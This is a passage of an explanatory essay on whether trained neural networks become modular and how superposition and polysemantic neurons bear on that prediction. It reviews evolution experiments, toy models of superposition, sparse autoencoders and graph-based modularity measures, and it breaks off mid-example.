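# Superposition and the prediction that trained neural networks become modular

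## The prediction of modular networks and the objection from shared neurons

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that each do one job and depend little on the rest. Animals are modular in this sense because separate organs, such as the heart and the liver, do different jobs. One argument predicts that training will make artificial neural networks modular too, provided that the problems they are trained on can be split into separate sub-problems. However, a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. If unrelated functions share neurons throughout a network, it is hard to see what its modules could be. Whether this refutes the prediction or only one version of it depends on what a module is made of.

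### Neurons, weights and directions

An artificial neural network is a function that does its arithmetic in many small units, its neurons. Each neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. In one common version the output of neuron j is

y_j = tanh(λ(Σ w_ij y_i + b))

where the y_i are the outputs of the neurons that feed into it, w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i, b is the bias, and λ sets how steep the curve is. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

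Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next, from the input (pixels, say) to the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good. Most networks today learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. The early experiments on modularity mostly used simulated evolution, which repeatedly selects the better networks and copies them with random mutations.

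A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer of 100 neurons produces a list of 100 activations, which can be pictured as a point in a 100-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space need not run along an axis. In a layer of two neurons, "both go up together" is a direction, and so is "one goes up as the other goes down". Researchers usually treat a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction of this kind. A set of directions defines a subspace, which also need not line up with individual neurons.

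### Why separable problems might produce separable networks

The prediction comes from thinking about what training favours. Some alignment researchers call a result a "selection theorem" if it describes which kinds of system natural selection, training or market competition will tend to produce across a broad class of environments. In *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on modularity, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) set out to find such a theorem. The project began at that year's AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with John Wentworth as mentor. Their starting point was an informal argument.

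Suppose a task has two sub-problems, A and B, and A sometimes changes while B stays the same, as when the temperature of an animal's surroundings changes but the terrain does not. If nearly every weight in a network contributes to both sub-problems, any adjustment that helps with A is likely to disturb B, and the search for a new solution has to cover nearly all the weights. A network with a separate part for each sub-problem needs to change only the part that handles A. If that part holds a tenth of the weights, the search has a tenth as many dimensions, which makes it much easier, so the network recovers sooner. Biologists use the term "modularly varying goals" for a regime in which the task keeps changing but always combines the same sub-problems. Under this regime, a process that rewards good performance should eventually favour networks whose parts match the parts of the problem.

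The inference that modular networks win because they adapt faster needs care. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq tried to define a modular change precisely. A change from one loss function (a measure of a network's error), L1, to another, L2, is modular if some network does well on L1, some network does well on L2, and the two are identical except inside a single module. As they pointed out, this guarantees only that a suitable modular network exists, not that selection will find it. They also conceded a further problem raised by a reader. Large networks can often do a task with about a tenth of their parameters, so almost any pair of tasks would meet the definition, because one could replace the tenth in use and leave the idle remainder unchanged.

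### The retina experiments

Most of the evidence comes from one toy problem. An artificial retina has eight pixels, four across and two down. The left and right halves may each contain one of a few target patterns, and the network must answer a question about both halves, such as whether both contain a target. A person would solve this by checking each half and combining the two answers.

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks on this problem. With the fixed goal "left and right", the networks solved the problem but had no recognisable parts. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final piece that combined the two outputs. Only that final piece had to change when the goal did. In a companion experiment, they evolved logic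 circuits, switching the goal every 20 generations, and again got modular designs. Surprisingly, these circuits also reached a given level of performance sooner than circuits evolved with a constant goal. Kashtan and Alon propose that varying goals guide the population to a region of network space where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that region seems to correspond to modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) suggests a mechanism for the speed-up, using a model simple enough to solve with equations.

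Connection costs can also make networks modular. A connection cost is a penalty on the number, size or length of a network's connections. Brains have such a cost because wiring takes up material and energy. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the retina goal fixed at "left and right" and compared evolution for performance alone with evolution for performance and low connection cost. Their networks had at most 15 neurons besides the eight inputs. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, and connection cost counted in only a quarter of the selection decisions, so that performance stayed the main objective. They scored modularity with Q, which splits a network into groups and compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected in a random network.

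| Measure in Clune and colleagues | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

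The adaptation figures are the best evidence for the selection argument's central step. The goal was new to all of these networks, and those from the connection-cost condition adapted to it roughly twenty times faster than the others. However, the connection cost still applied after the goal changed, so the comparison does not separate the effect of modularity from the cost's other effects.

The experiment also shows why selecting for performance alone does not produce modules. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity, and found perfect solutions across the range. Many non-modular networks solve the retina problem as well as modular ones do, so selection based only on performance does not push evolution away from them. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) also reports that solutions to the retina problem tend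 to be non-modular, even though the task is modular and evolution could benefit from splitting it up.

Two other findings should temper any general conclusion. Penalising connections raised Q, though by less, even on a task with no natural parts, where the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. A high Q can thus reflect the penalty as well as a match between the network's parts and the problem's parts. Clune and colleagues also mention a 1992 study in which penalising long connections made networks more modular under one learning algorithm but not under others.

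### A replication that mostly failed

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq tried to reproduce the 2005 retina result and could not. Their networks were equally non-modular under fixed and alternating goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They said the replication had only "mostly failed" because they had not tried the logic circuits and had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce. They doubted that the rule should matter, since an effect general enough to explain modularity throughout biology should survive small changes in set-up.

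Their proposed explanation concerns the selection argument itself. A modular network adapts well to a whole range of modular changes, but for any one change, there may be an entangled network that happens to need even less adjustment. If the change happens once and without warning, nothing favours that network. But the 2005 set-up switches between "and" and "or" repeatedly, so selection can favour the networks that happen to be best at exactly that switch. The set-up would then reward being tuned to the switch instead of being adaptable, as was intended. This fits the result in Clune and colleagues' adaptation test, where the switch was new to the networks and the modular ones did better.

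It fits less well with another result in the same 2013 work. Clune and colleagues also ran alternating goals on the retina problem, with no connection cost, and at the most favourable rates of switching they got modularity about as high as connection costs alone produced. So two of the three groups have found that alternating goals produce modularity. The 2022 team acknowledged that their search procedure might have been unable to find the modular solutions. To separate the explanations, they suggested drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-tasks and never using one twice, so that tuning to one switch would be useless. For example, a network might be given two handwritten digits and have to output *a* times the first plus *b* times the second, with *a* and *b* changing during training.

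*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a parallel result in simulated gene networks. Its hosts and parasites evolve while the target pattern of gene activity alternates, and modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. In the main version the entire target alternates, which leaves no shared sub-problem to preserve, so the selection argument would make no prediction. Modules also failed to evolve in a variant where only half the genes took part in the contest, which is harder to reconcile with the argument. Still, the model differs from the retina networks in so many ways that it can do little more than make the team's explanation more plausible.

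The selection argument also has a version that doesn't need changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) considers one genotype that has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, as the cells of a body do. Modules arise because a new pattern must not obstruct the old ones. This is arguably the closer analogy for a large network today, which must serve many tasks with one set of weights and isn't trained by repeatedly switching between two goals. Researchers can deliberately push such networks towards modules. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), reinforcement-learning networks develop separate modules for the two axes of movement as the connection cost rises, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) gets modular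 wiring from a penalty modelled on noise. These results don't show whether ordinary training does anything similar.

### Four things that "modular" can mean

So far, "modular" has meant roughly that a diagram of the network falls into clusters. But the word is used for at least four different properties, and the objection from shared neurons applies to them very differently.

Two functions have *separate locations* if they use different neurons or weights. For example, the two functions of a retina network have separate locations if neurons 1 to 4 check the left half and neurons 5 to 8 check the right half.

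Two functions have *separate effects* if one can remove or change one while sparing the other. This can be true even when their locations are not separate. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to carry two unrelated signals, a and b, and that the first neuron's activation is a + b while the second's is a − b. Both neurons then carry both signals. The next layer can recover a as half the sum of the two activations and b as half their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Deleting the first neuron corrupts both signals, since the next layer now recovers a as 1 and b as −1. But if we instead remove the direction in which both neurons rise together, the activations become 1 and −1, so the next layer recovers a as 0 and b as 1, which removes a and leaves b unchanged. Removing the other direction removes b and leaves a unchanged. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double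 dissociation, and here it holds for directions but not for neurons.

Either of the two properties can occur without the other. If one group of neurons finds a face in a picture and another uses that result to name the person, deleting the first group will ruin the naming, however far apart the groups are.

*Sparse use* means that only a few of the network's parts matter on any one input. A network that recognises objects might have parts for feathers, wheels and lettering, and on a photograph of a parrot it would use the feather part and hardly use the other two. Sparse use doesn't determine how the parts relate to each other across all inputs. Even if each photograph used only three parts out of a hundred, every part might still work with every other part over a million photographs.

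*Sparse interaction*, which rules this out, means that the parts fall into groups with many connections within groups and few between them. The tidy retina network has this property because the left-hand neurons connect to each other, the right-hand neurons do the same, and the two groups connect only near the output. Q measures sparse interaction, with neurons as the parts.

### The objection, premise by premise

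With these distinctions in hand, the objection from shared neurons goes as follows.

1. Training selects for modular networks when the environment is modular.
2. The modules are groups of neurons or weights.
3. Trained networks put unrelated features on the same neurons.
4. Functions that share neurons are not separable.

So the prediction fails: trained networks do not have the modules that they ought to have.

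Premise 1 is the prediction itself, which the objector grants in order to derive a problem from it. The retina experiments leave it in some doubt. But if it is false because selection favours networks tuned to one switch, or because entangled solutions are too common, its falsity has nothing to do with shared neurons. The objection also assumes that the networks' environment is modular, which the list leaves out. Without that assumption, entangled functions inside a language model would be no evidence against premise 1.

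Premise 3 is an observation. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is one possible cause of this. Some networks will have more of these neurons than others, but for the objection it is enough that they are common.

Premises 2 and 4 matter most. The claim that modules are groups of neurons or weights comes from the experiments, where a network had 15 neurons and the natural way to look for parts was to draw the wiring and see whether it clustered. The selection argument doesn't obviously require this claim. The modular network had an advantage because one function could change without disturbing the other, which requires the functions to have separate effects. Putting them in separate locations is one way to achieve this, but the two-neuron layer above achieves it another way.

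An objector could reasonably reply that training acts on weights, and that mutating a single weight into the first of those two neurons would disturb both signals. Changing a without changing b requires coordinated changes to the weights into both neurons. Simulated evolution mutates weights one at a time, so it is unlikely to make such a change, and separate locations may be the only kind of separation that helps. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it can make the coordinated change in a single step. Premise 2 is therefore better supported for the evolved networks of 2005 and 2013 than for the networks in which people have found polysemantic neurons.

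If "separable" means having separate locations, the claim that functions sharing neurons are not separable is true but only restates premise 3. If it means having separate effects, the two-neuron layer is a counterexample, though an easy one, because two neurons have room for two signals in directions at right angles. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions must overlap, and removing one feature also removes part of others. This overlap might make functions inseparable in practice, or it might do so little damage that the separation is good enough for any purpose we care about. To find out which, we would need to measure how much the directions overlap and how often the features occur together, and counting polysemantic neurons does not measure either.

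McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq saw the difficulty with premise 2 while their project was still under way. They had been trying to design a better measure of modularity, one that tracks the flow of information instead of counting connections as Q does, and they had assumed that modules would be sets of neurons. They began to doubt this after a comment from another researcher, Quintin Pope. They took polysemantic neurons as a hint that the neuron is not the best unit for describing what a network computes. If so, defining modules as sets of neurons still gave too much importance to the network's physical layout. They were considering defining modules as subspaces instead, so that a module could consist of directions that involve many neurons. They called this thinking "in its infancy" and offered no measure or experiment.

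## What superposition is, and when networks show it

Premise 3 of the objection, that unrelated features share neurons, is different from superposition, though people often treat them as the same. The difference matters for the objection because superposition makes directions overlap, which is an obstacle to modules made of directions. Shared neurons alone are not an obstacle, as the two-neuron layer showed. Much of the objection's force therefore comes from superposition rather than from polysemantic neurons as such.

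### A network with too few dimensions

Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition before anyone clearly showed it in a trained network. Mathematicians had also long studied a related technique, compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a smaller set of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) then demonstrated superposition in a trained network small enough to observe it directly.

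The network has to squeeze n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them. Each number x_i is a feature. The researchers made up the data, so they knew exactly which features existed. Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network is

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the compressed layer and x' is the network's attempt to reconstruct x. Column i of the weight matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i in the compressed layer. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction, b is a list of biases, and ReLU is a fixed curve that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance I_i:

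L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the layer stored depended on how sparse they were. When no feature was ever absent, the layer stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found the same progression with 20 features and five dimensions, where the less important features were the first to share dimensions. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however sparse they were.

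To see why the ReLU matters, write out what the network returns for a single feature:

x'_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference from the other features, and its size depends on the overlaps W_i·W_j. For directions of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Without the ReLU, any overlap causes an error as soon as one of the two features is active, and this error always increases the loss by at least as much as representing the extra feature reduces it. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative total into zero, which is the right answer for an absent feature. A negative bias likewise prevents errors from small positive overlaps.

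### Why the change is abrupt

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, the layer stores h = x_1 − x_2. A positive h means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active and cancel out.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for two features, each either 0 or 1 and independently active with probability p. Storing one feature and always answering zero for the other gives an error of p. Sharing gives 2p², because both answers are wrong whenever both features are active, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a smaller importance I, the error weighted by importance is Ip for dropping the second and (1 + I)p² for sharing,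 so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). For a second feature a tenth as important as the first, that threshold is about 9%.

Both losses change smoothly as p changes, but the option with the lower loss switches abruptly where they cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries between networks that dropped the extra feature, networks that made it share a dimension and networks that gave it its own. These boundaries resembled the ones they had calculated by comparing the losses of the obvious arrangements. They found similar results with three features in two dimensions.

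### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows both how superposition works and how it fails. Its five directions have length 1, lie in a plane 72 degrees apart, and are numbered in order around the circle. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.309, and all other pairs have an overlap of −0.809. Every bias is −0.309, and each active feature has the value 1.

If only feature 1 is active, the network returns 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 for it, which is lower than it should be. It returns zero for every other feature, because each neighbour gets 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 and the other two get negative numbers, which become zero. The table gives the results for other combinations.

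| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, each pushes the other's total down to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the network misses both. They also push up the total for feature 2, which lies between them, so the network outputs 0.309 for it although it is absent. When all five features are active, their directions cancel and leave the layer in the same state as when nothing is active, so no method of reading the layer could distinguish these two inputs.

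The pentagon stores five features well when such clashes are rare and very badly when they are common. Suppose that each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the rest. Then exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, and exactly two features that are not neighbours are active on about 1%. If each feature is instead active on half of inputs, these two cases are equally common, at about 16% each, and three or more features are active on half of all inputs.

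The example simplifies by using directions of length 1. In the trained networks, they are somewhat longer, which offsets the negative bias. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the output for a feature that occurs alone is 0.99. But features 1 and 3 still vanish when they occur together, and the false signal for feature 2 grows to about 0.44.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They scaled the feature's direction to length 1, added up the squared overlaps of all the features' directions with it, including the feature's own, and divided the squared length of the feature's original direction by that total. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1/2.5, or two fifths, of a dimension, and the five shares add up to the two available dimensions. When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered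 at particular fractions, such as one half for opposite pairs and two thirds for triangles. Superposition therefore includes many arrangements, and training can also jump between them. When they made one feature in a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped.

### What later work kept and revised

According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found the same basic trade-off in a related model that they could solve exactly. The most important features get a dimension each, the least important are dropped, and those in between can share. Sharing is worthwhile only when a feature's kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the feature's value divided by the square of its average second power, and it is high when the value is usually near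 zero and occasionally large. If a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, its kurtosis is 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs. Sparsity therefore favors sharing in this model by raising the kurtosis.

Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a network with no bias that stores two features in one dimension, and found a fourth possible outcome. If both features are important and often active, the network may store roughly their sum and output half of that sum for each, so its outputs don't distinguish the two.

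Later work has given less support to the geometric shapes. The model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to put many features into one large overlapping group where the original network forms small polygons. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found clusters and rings when the features were correlated, since correlations help determine which features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their toy model, and they thought it very unclear how much of their work would carry over to real networks. It is reasonable to conclude from the toy model that a network trained by gradient descent can store more features than it has dimensions, and that it does so when the features are rare enough for the benefit of storing more of them to outweigh the interference.

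### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

To apply the idea outside a toy model, we need a definition that does not depend on how the data were made. Shi and colleagues adopt one with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, and a single decoder (a rule for reading features back from the activations) must recover all of the features to a stated accuracy. We say a layer is in superposition if the features that meet both conditions outnumber its dimensions.

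Neurons are not part of this definition. Both neurons in the two-neuron layer from the previous section are polysemantic, but the layer fails the first condition because its directions are at right angles. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition for several reasons.

Neurons can be polysemantic, responding to several features, even without superposition, because training may never align features with neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure to align them. But when features rarely occur together, misalignment rarely causes mistakes, so the pressure is weak. Sometimes the computation itself works by mixing features. A layer can multiply two numbers by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons tracking x + y and others x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responded to both,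 although the problem has only two dimensions. Arguably, x + y and x − y are the true features here, and the neurons looked polysemantic because the researcher had the wrong features in mind.

A network may also represent something in a way that no single direction captures. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane. A neuron active along part of this circle would respond to several days, but not because seven separate features were packed into the plane. This interpretation is contested, because compressing correlated features can also produce a circle.

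In an extreme case, a layer may have no meaningful features. Suppose ten neurons store the serial numbers of 1,024 memorised items in binary, one digit per neuron. Each neuron is on for 512 unrelated items. If each item counts as a feature, the layer represents 1,024 features in ten dimensions and is in superposition. But it is much simpler to describe the layer as storing ten binary digits. The number of features in a layer depends on how we define a feature, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any of them.

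A neuron can also seem to track several unrelated things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that a network's concepts need not be ones that people have words for. Suppose a neuron tracks the entropy of a gas. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see it respond when the gas warmed up and when two gases mixed, and might well conclude that it tracked two unrelated things.

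### Sharing when there is room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found another cause of shared neurons, besides a shortage of dimensions or a mismatch between neurons and features. They call it incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, the study used networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Because a network's weights are random before training, several features may start out closest to the same neuron. Training then strengthens these connections. If training also includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity, the features can keep sharing that neuron even though unused neurons are available. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

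Incidental sharing matters for the prediction of modular networks because it doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons. If superposition caused all sharing, a wide enough network could in principle give every function its own neurons, and we could attribute the lack of neuron-based modules to limited size. But incidental sharing would remain in the wider network. Nobody has measured how much of the sharing in any real network comes from each cause.

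### Distributed codes and mixed selectivity

Superposition is easily confused with distributed coding, an older idea from neuroscience and psychology. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents each thing, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Either can occur without the other. The two-neuron layer has a distributed code without superposition. When two features point in opposite directions along a single neuron, the layer is in superposition because it holds two features in one dimension, but the code isn't distributed because each feature uses only that neuron.

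Mixed selectivity is the tendency of some neurons in the brain to respond to combinations of variables, such as an object that is both red and moving left. Its proposed benefit is that it spreads the activity of a population of neurons over more dimensions, so that a simple readout can distinguish more combinations, whereas superposition fits many features into few dimensions. For instance, no weighted sum of a "red" neuron and a "moving left" neuron can pick out the objects that have exactly one of the two properties, but adding a third neuron that responds to the combination makes this possible. Shi and colleagues also note that superposition works because most features are absent most of the time, while in the models of mixed selectivity they review, every variable has a value on every trial.

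### The evidence in language models

Language seems to meet the toy model's conditions. Most words in a text do not refer to a particular famous person or belong to a passage about music, so features like these are sparse, and they far outnumber the neurons in a layer. A layer also has room for many features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, a network may not represent every feature that would be useful. A layer with 10,000 dimensions might represent only a few thousand of the millions of properties a text can have, and then it would not need superposition.

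Researchers have directly observed polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and Barez and colleagues report that many studies have found polysemantic neurons to be widespread. This is good evidence for premise 3, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Researchers often interpret a neuron by listing the inputs that activate it most and looking for a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested this procedure on BERT, an early language model. Annotators saw patterns in 80% of the lists for individual coordinates of the model's final layer and in 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences. The patterns reflect real structure in how the model arranges sentences, but finding one doesn't show that the model uses that neuron or direction for anything. Barez and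 colleagues accordingly use a stricter definition of polysemantic neurons, which requires that changing the neuron's activation should affect behaviour connected with both concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) come closer to showing superposition itself. In the Pythia language models, they found that single neurons in the early layers could distinguish a compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its parts, but also responded to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other combinations they observed. One would expect this if the model spread each phrase over several shared neurons and relied on clashes being rare. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the phrases could instead be built from a smaller number of finer features, and Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than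 neurons.

A second piece of evidence is how performance improves with size. Liu and colleagues (2025) derive from a toy model that, under strong superposition, a network's error should fall in proportion to one over its width, because interference falls at that rate. In publicly available language models, they estimate an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. They treat every token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examine the final step, which turns the model's activations into a score for each token. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so overlap at that step is unavoidable. The measurements don't cover the middle layers, where most of the computation happens. The agreement between the exponents also doesn't prove that interference drives the improvement.

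Many people are confident in superposition because of a different result. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, have extracted millions of directions from language models. Many of these are easier to interpret than neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. This suggests but does not prove that the model has millions of features in a layer with only thousands of dimensions.

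Finding more interpretable directions than a layer has dimensions does not prove superposition, because the researcher chooses how many directions the method lists, and the method can fill a long list even without superposition. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and represents only "dog" and "barking", along directions at right angles, and that the two often occur together. The method is designed to describe inputs with few directions, so it may add a third for "barking dog", which describes a common input with one direction instead of two. The list then has three interpretable directions, but the layer still has only two features. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features without superposition, and they call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions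 were frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including an automated test of interpretability. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the method has found the model's own features.

The directions that do change behaviour are better evidence, because the model's later layers must be responding to something along them. But one could say the same of the two directions in the two-neuron layer. Effects on behaviour show that particular directions matter, but not how many features there are, which is what superposition is about.

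To establish superposition directly, a researcher would have to fix a list of features in advance, choose a layer and a standard of accuracy, and show that a single decoder can recover more of those features than the layer has dimensions. The choice of decoder matters because, with two features in one dimension, no purely linear decoder can account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder becomes almost perfect as they get rarer. A failed linear test would therefore not be evidence against superposition. Shi and colleagues found no such count of recoverable features for any of the trained networks in their survey.

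## Modules made of neurons and modules made of directions

Premise 2 of the objection is that modules are groups of neurons or weights. Most researchers looking for modules in trained networks have assumed this too, partly because their tools come from the study of graphs, and a graph has to have a fixed set of nodes. If the assumption is wrong, a network whose functions are completely separable can still get the lowest possible modularity score with these tools.

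### Scoring a network as a graph

To score a network, a researcher treats each neuron as a node and each weight as a connection whose strength is the weight's absolute value. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its connections. The volume of a group of neurons X, written vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees, and W(X, Y) is the total strength of the connections between groups X and Y.

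For a network V divided into k groups X_1 to X_k, the simplest form of Q, the score from the retina experiments, is

Q = Σ_i [W(X_i, X_i)/vol(V) − (vol(X_i)/vol(V))²]

The first term is the fraction of all connection strength that lies inside group i. (W(X_i, X_i) counts each internal connection twice, once from each end, as the volume does.) The second term is the fraction expected there if the network were rewired at random while keeping every neuron's degree. A Q of zero means the division is no better than chance.

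The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much connection strength crosses between groups:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, V∖X_i)/vol(X_i)

V∖X_i is the set of neurons outside group i. Each term is the fraction of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups, so a low n-cut indicates a modular network. With 12 equal groups and no structure, 11/12 of each group's strength would go to other groups and the n-cut would be 11. Some studies, such as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), halve the sum, so raw values from different studies are not always comparable. When all the groups have the same volume, Q equals 1 − (1 + n-cut)/k, so the same division into k groups is best by both measures.

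Neither formula includes what the neurons do on any input. Both also depend on using neurons as nodes, because describing the same layer with different axes would change the connections and the score.

### What graph measures found in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues measured the n-cut of image classifiers divided into 12 groups in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), continuing the approach of *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Any unevenness in the weights produces some clustering, so they compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. If a network is more clustered than its shuffled copies, its clustering comes from how training arranged the weights and not just from how large or sparse they are.

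The results depended heavily on how the network was trained. Dropout (switching off random neurons during training) made small networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing more clustered than their shuffled copies, while common penalties on large weights tended to have the opposite effect. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were all more clustered than nearly all of their 100 shuffled copies. But a medium-sized network trained on smaller photographs usually wasn't, unless Filan and colleagues used dropout and then pruned the network (removed most of its weights).

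One of their experiments is directly relevant to premise 1. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks on one of two tasks. In the first, the digits always matched, and the network had to name the digit. In the second, the digits were unrelated, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would help to process each half separately before combining them. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks trained on sums were more clustered than the other networks, but their raw n-cut was no lower. When Filan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, networks trained on the task with separable parts were somewhat more clustered on both measures. This is modest evidence that gradient descent produces more clustered networks when the problem is separable, as predicted.

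The n-cut can be misleading even if modules are groups of neurons. It ignores biases, but a large negative bias can keep a ReLU neuron permanently off, however strong its connections are. Filan and colleagues also found a few networks with an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because the score did not reflect the structure of the other neurons. A more fundamental problem is that a cluster of neurons does not necessarily perform a single function.

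### Looking for a function among the weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from a function and looked for the weights that carry it out. They froze a trained network, chose a sub-task, and trained a mask that either kept or removed each weight. The training objective favoured good performance on the sub-task and penalised every weight kept, which left a small subnetwork sufficient for the sub-task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and restores the others, which tests whether the rest of the network can function without them.

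In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with different input and output neurons for each. One was an ordinary feedforward network and the other was an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and carries information between them. After they removed the weights that the mask had selected for the first sum, the LSTM got 2% of first sums and 100% of second sums right. The feedforward network got 20% and 94% right. So the networks used largely separate weights for the two sums.

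This is less impressive than it looks, because both sums required the same operation and the network had learned it twice. In a companion experiment, a network added or multiplied using the same input and output neurons. The two operations shared many weights in the outer layers but fewer in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on whether two functions used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar, so some of the separation may come from how the experimenters laid out the task. However, they also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class, even though all classes shared input pixels. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

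They masked weights instead of grouping neurons because two functions can share a neuron without sharing any of the weights that do the computing. In that case the neuron is only a "wire" that carries both signals.

### How a rotation can hide two modules

The two-neuron layer from earlier makes this precise. Suppose a small network receives two independent signals, a and b, and has to output both unchanged. Its hidden layer has two neurons, without biases or an activation curve:

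h_1 = (a + b)/√2

h_2 = (a − b)/√2

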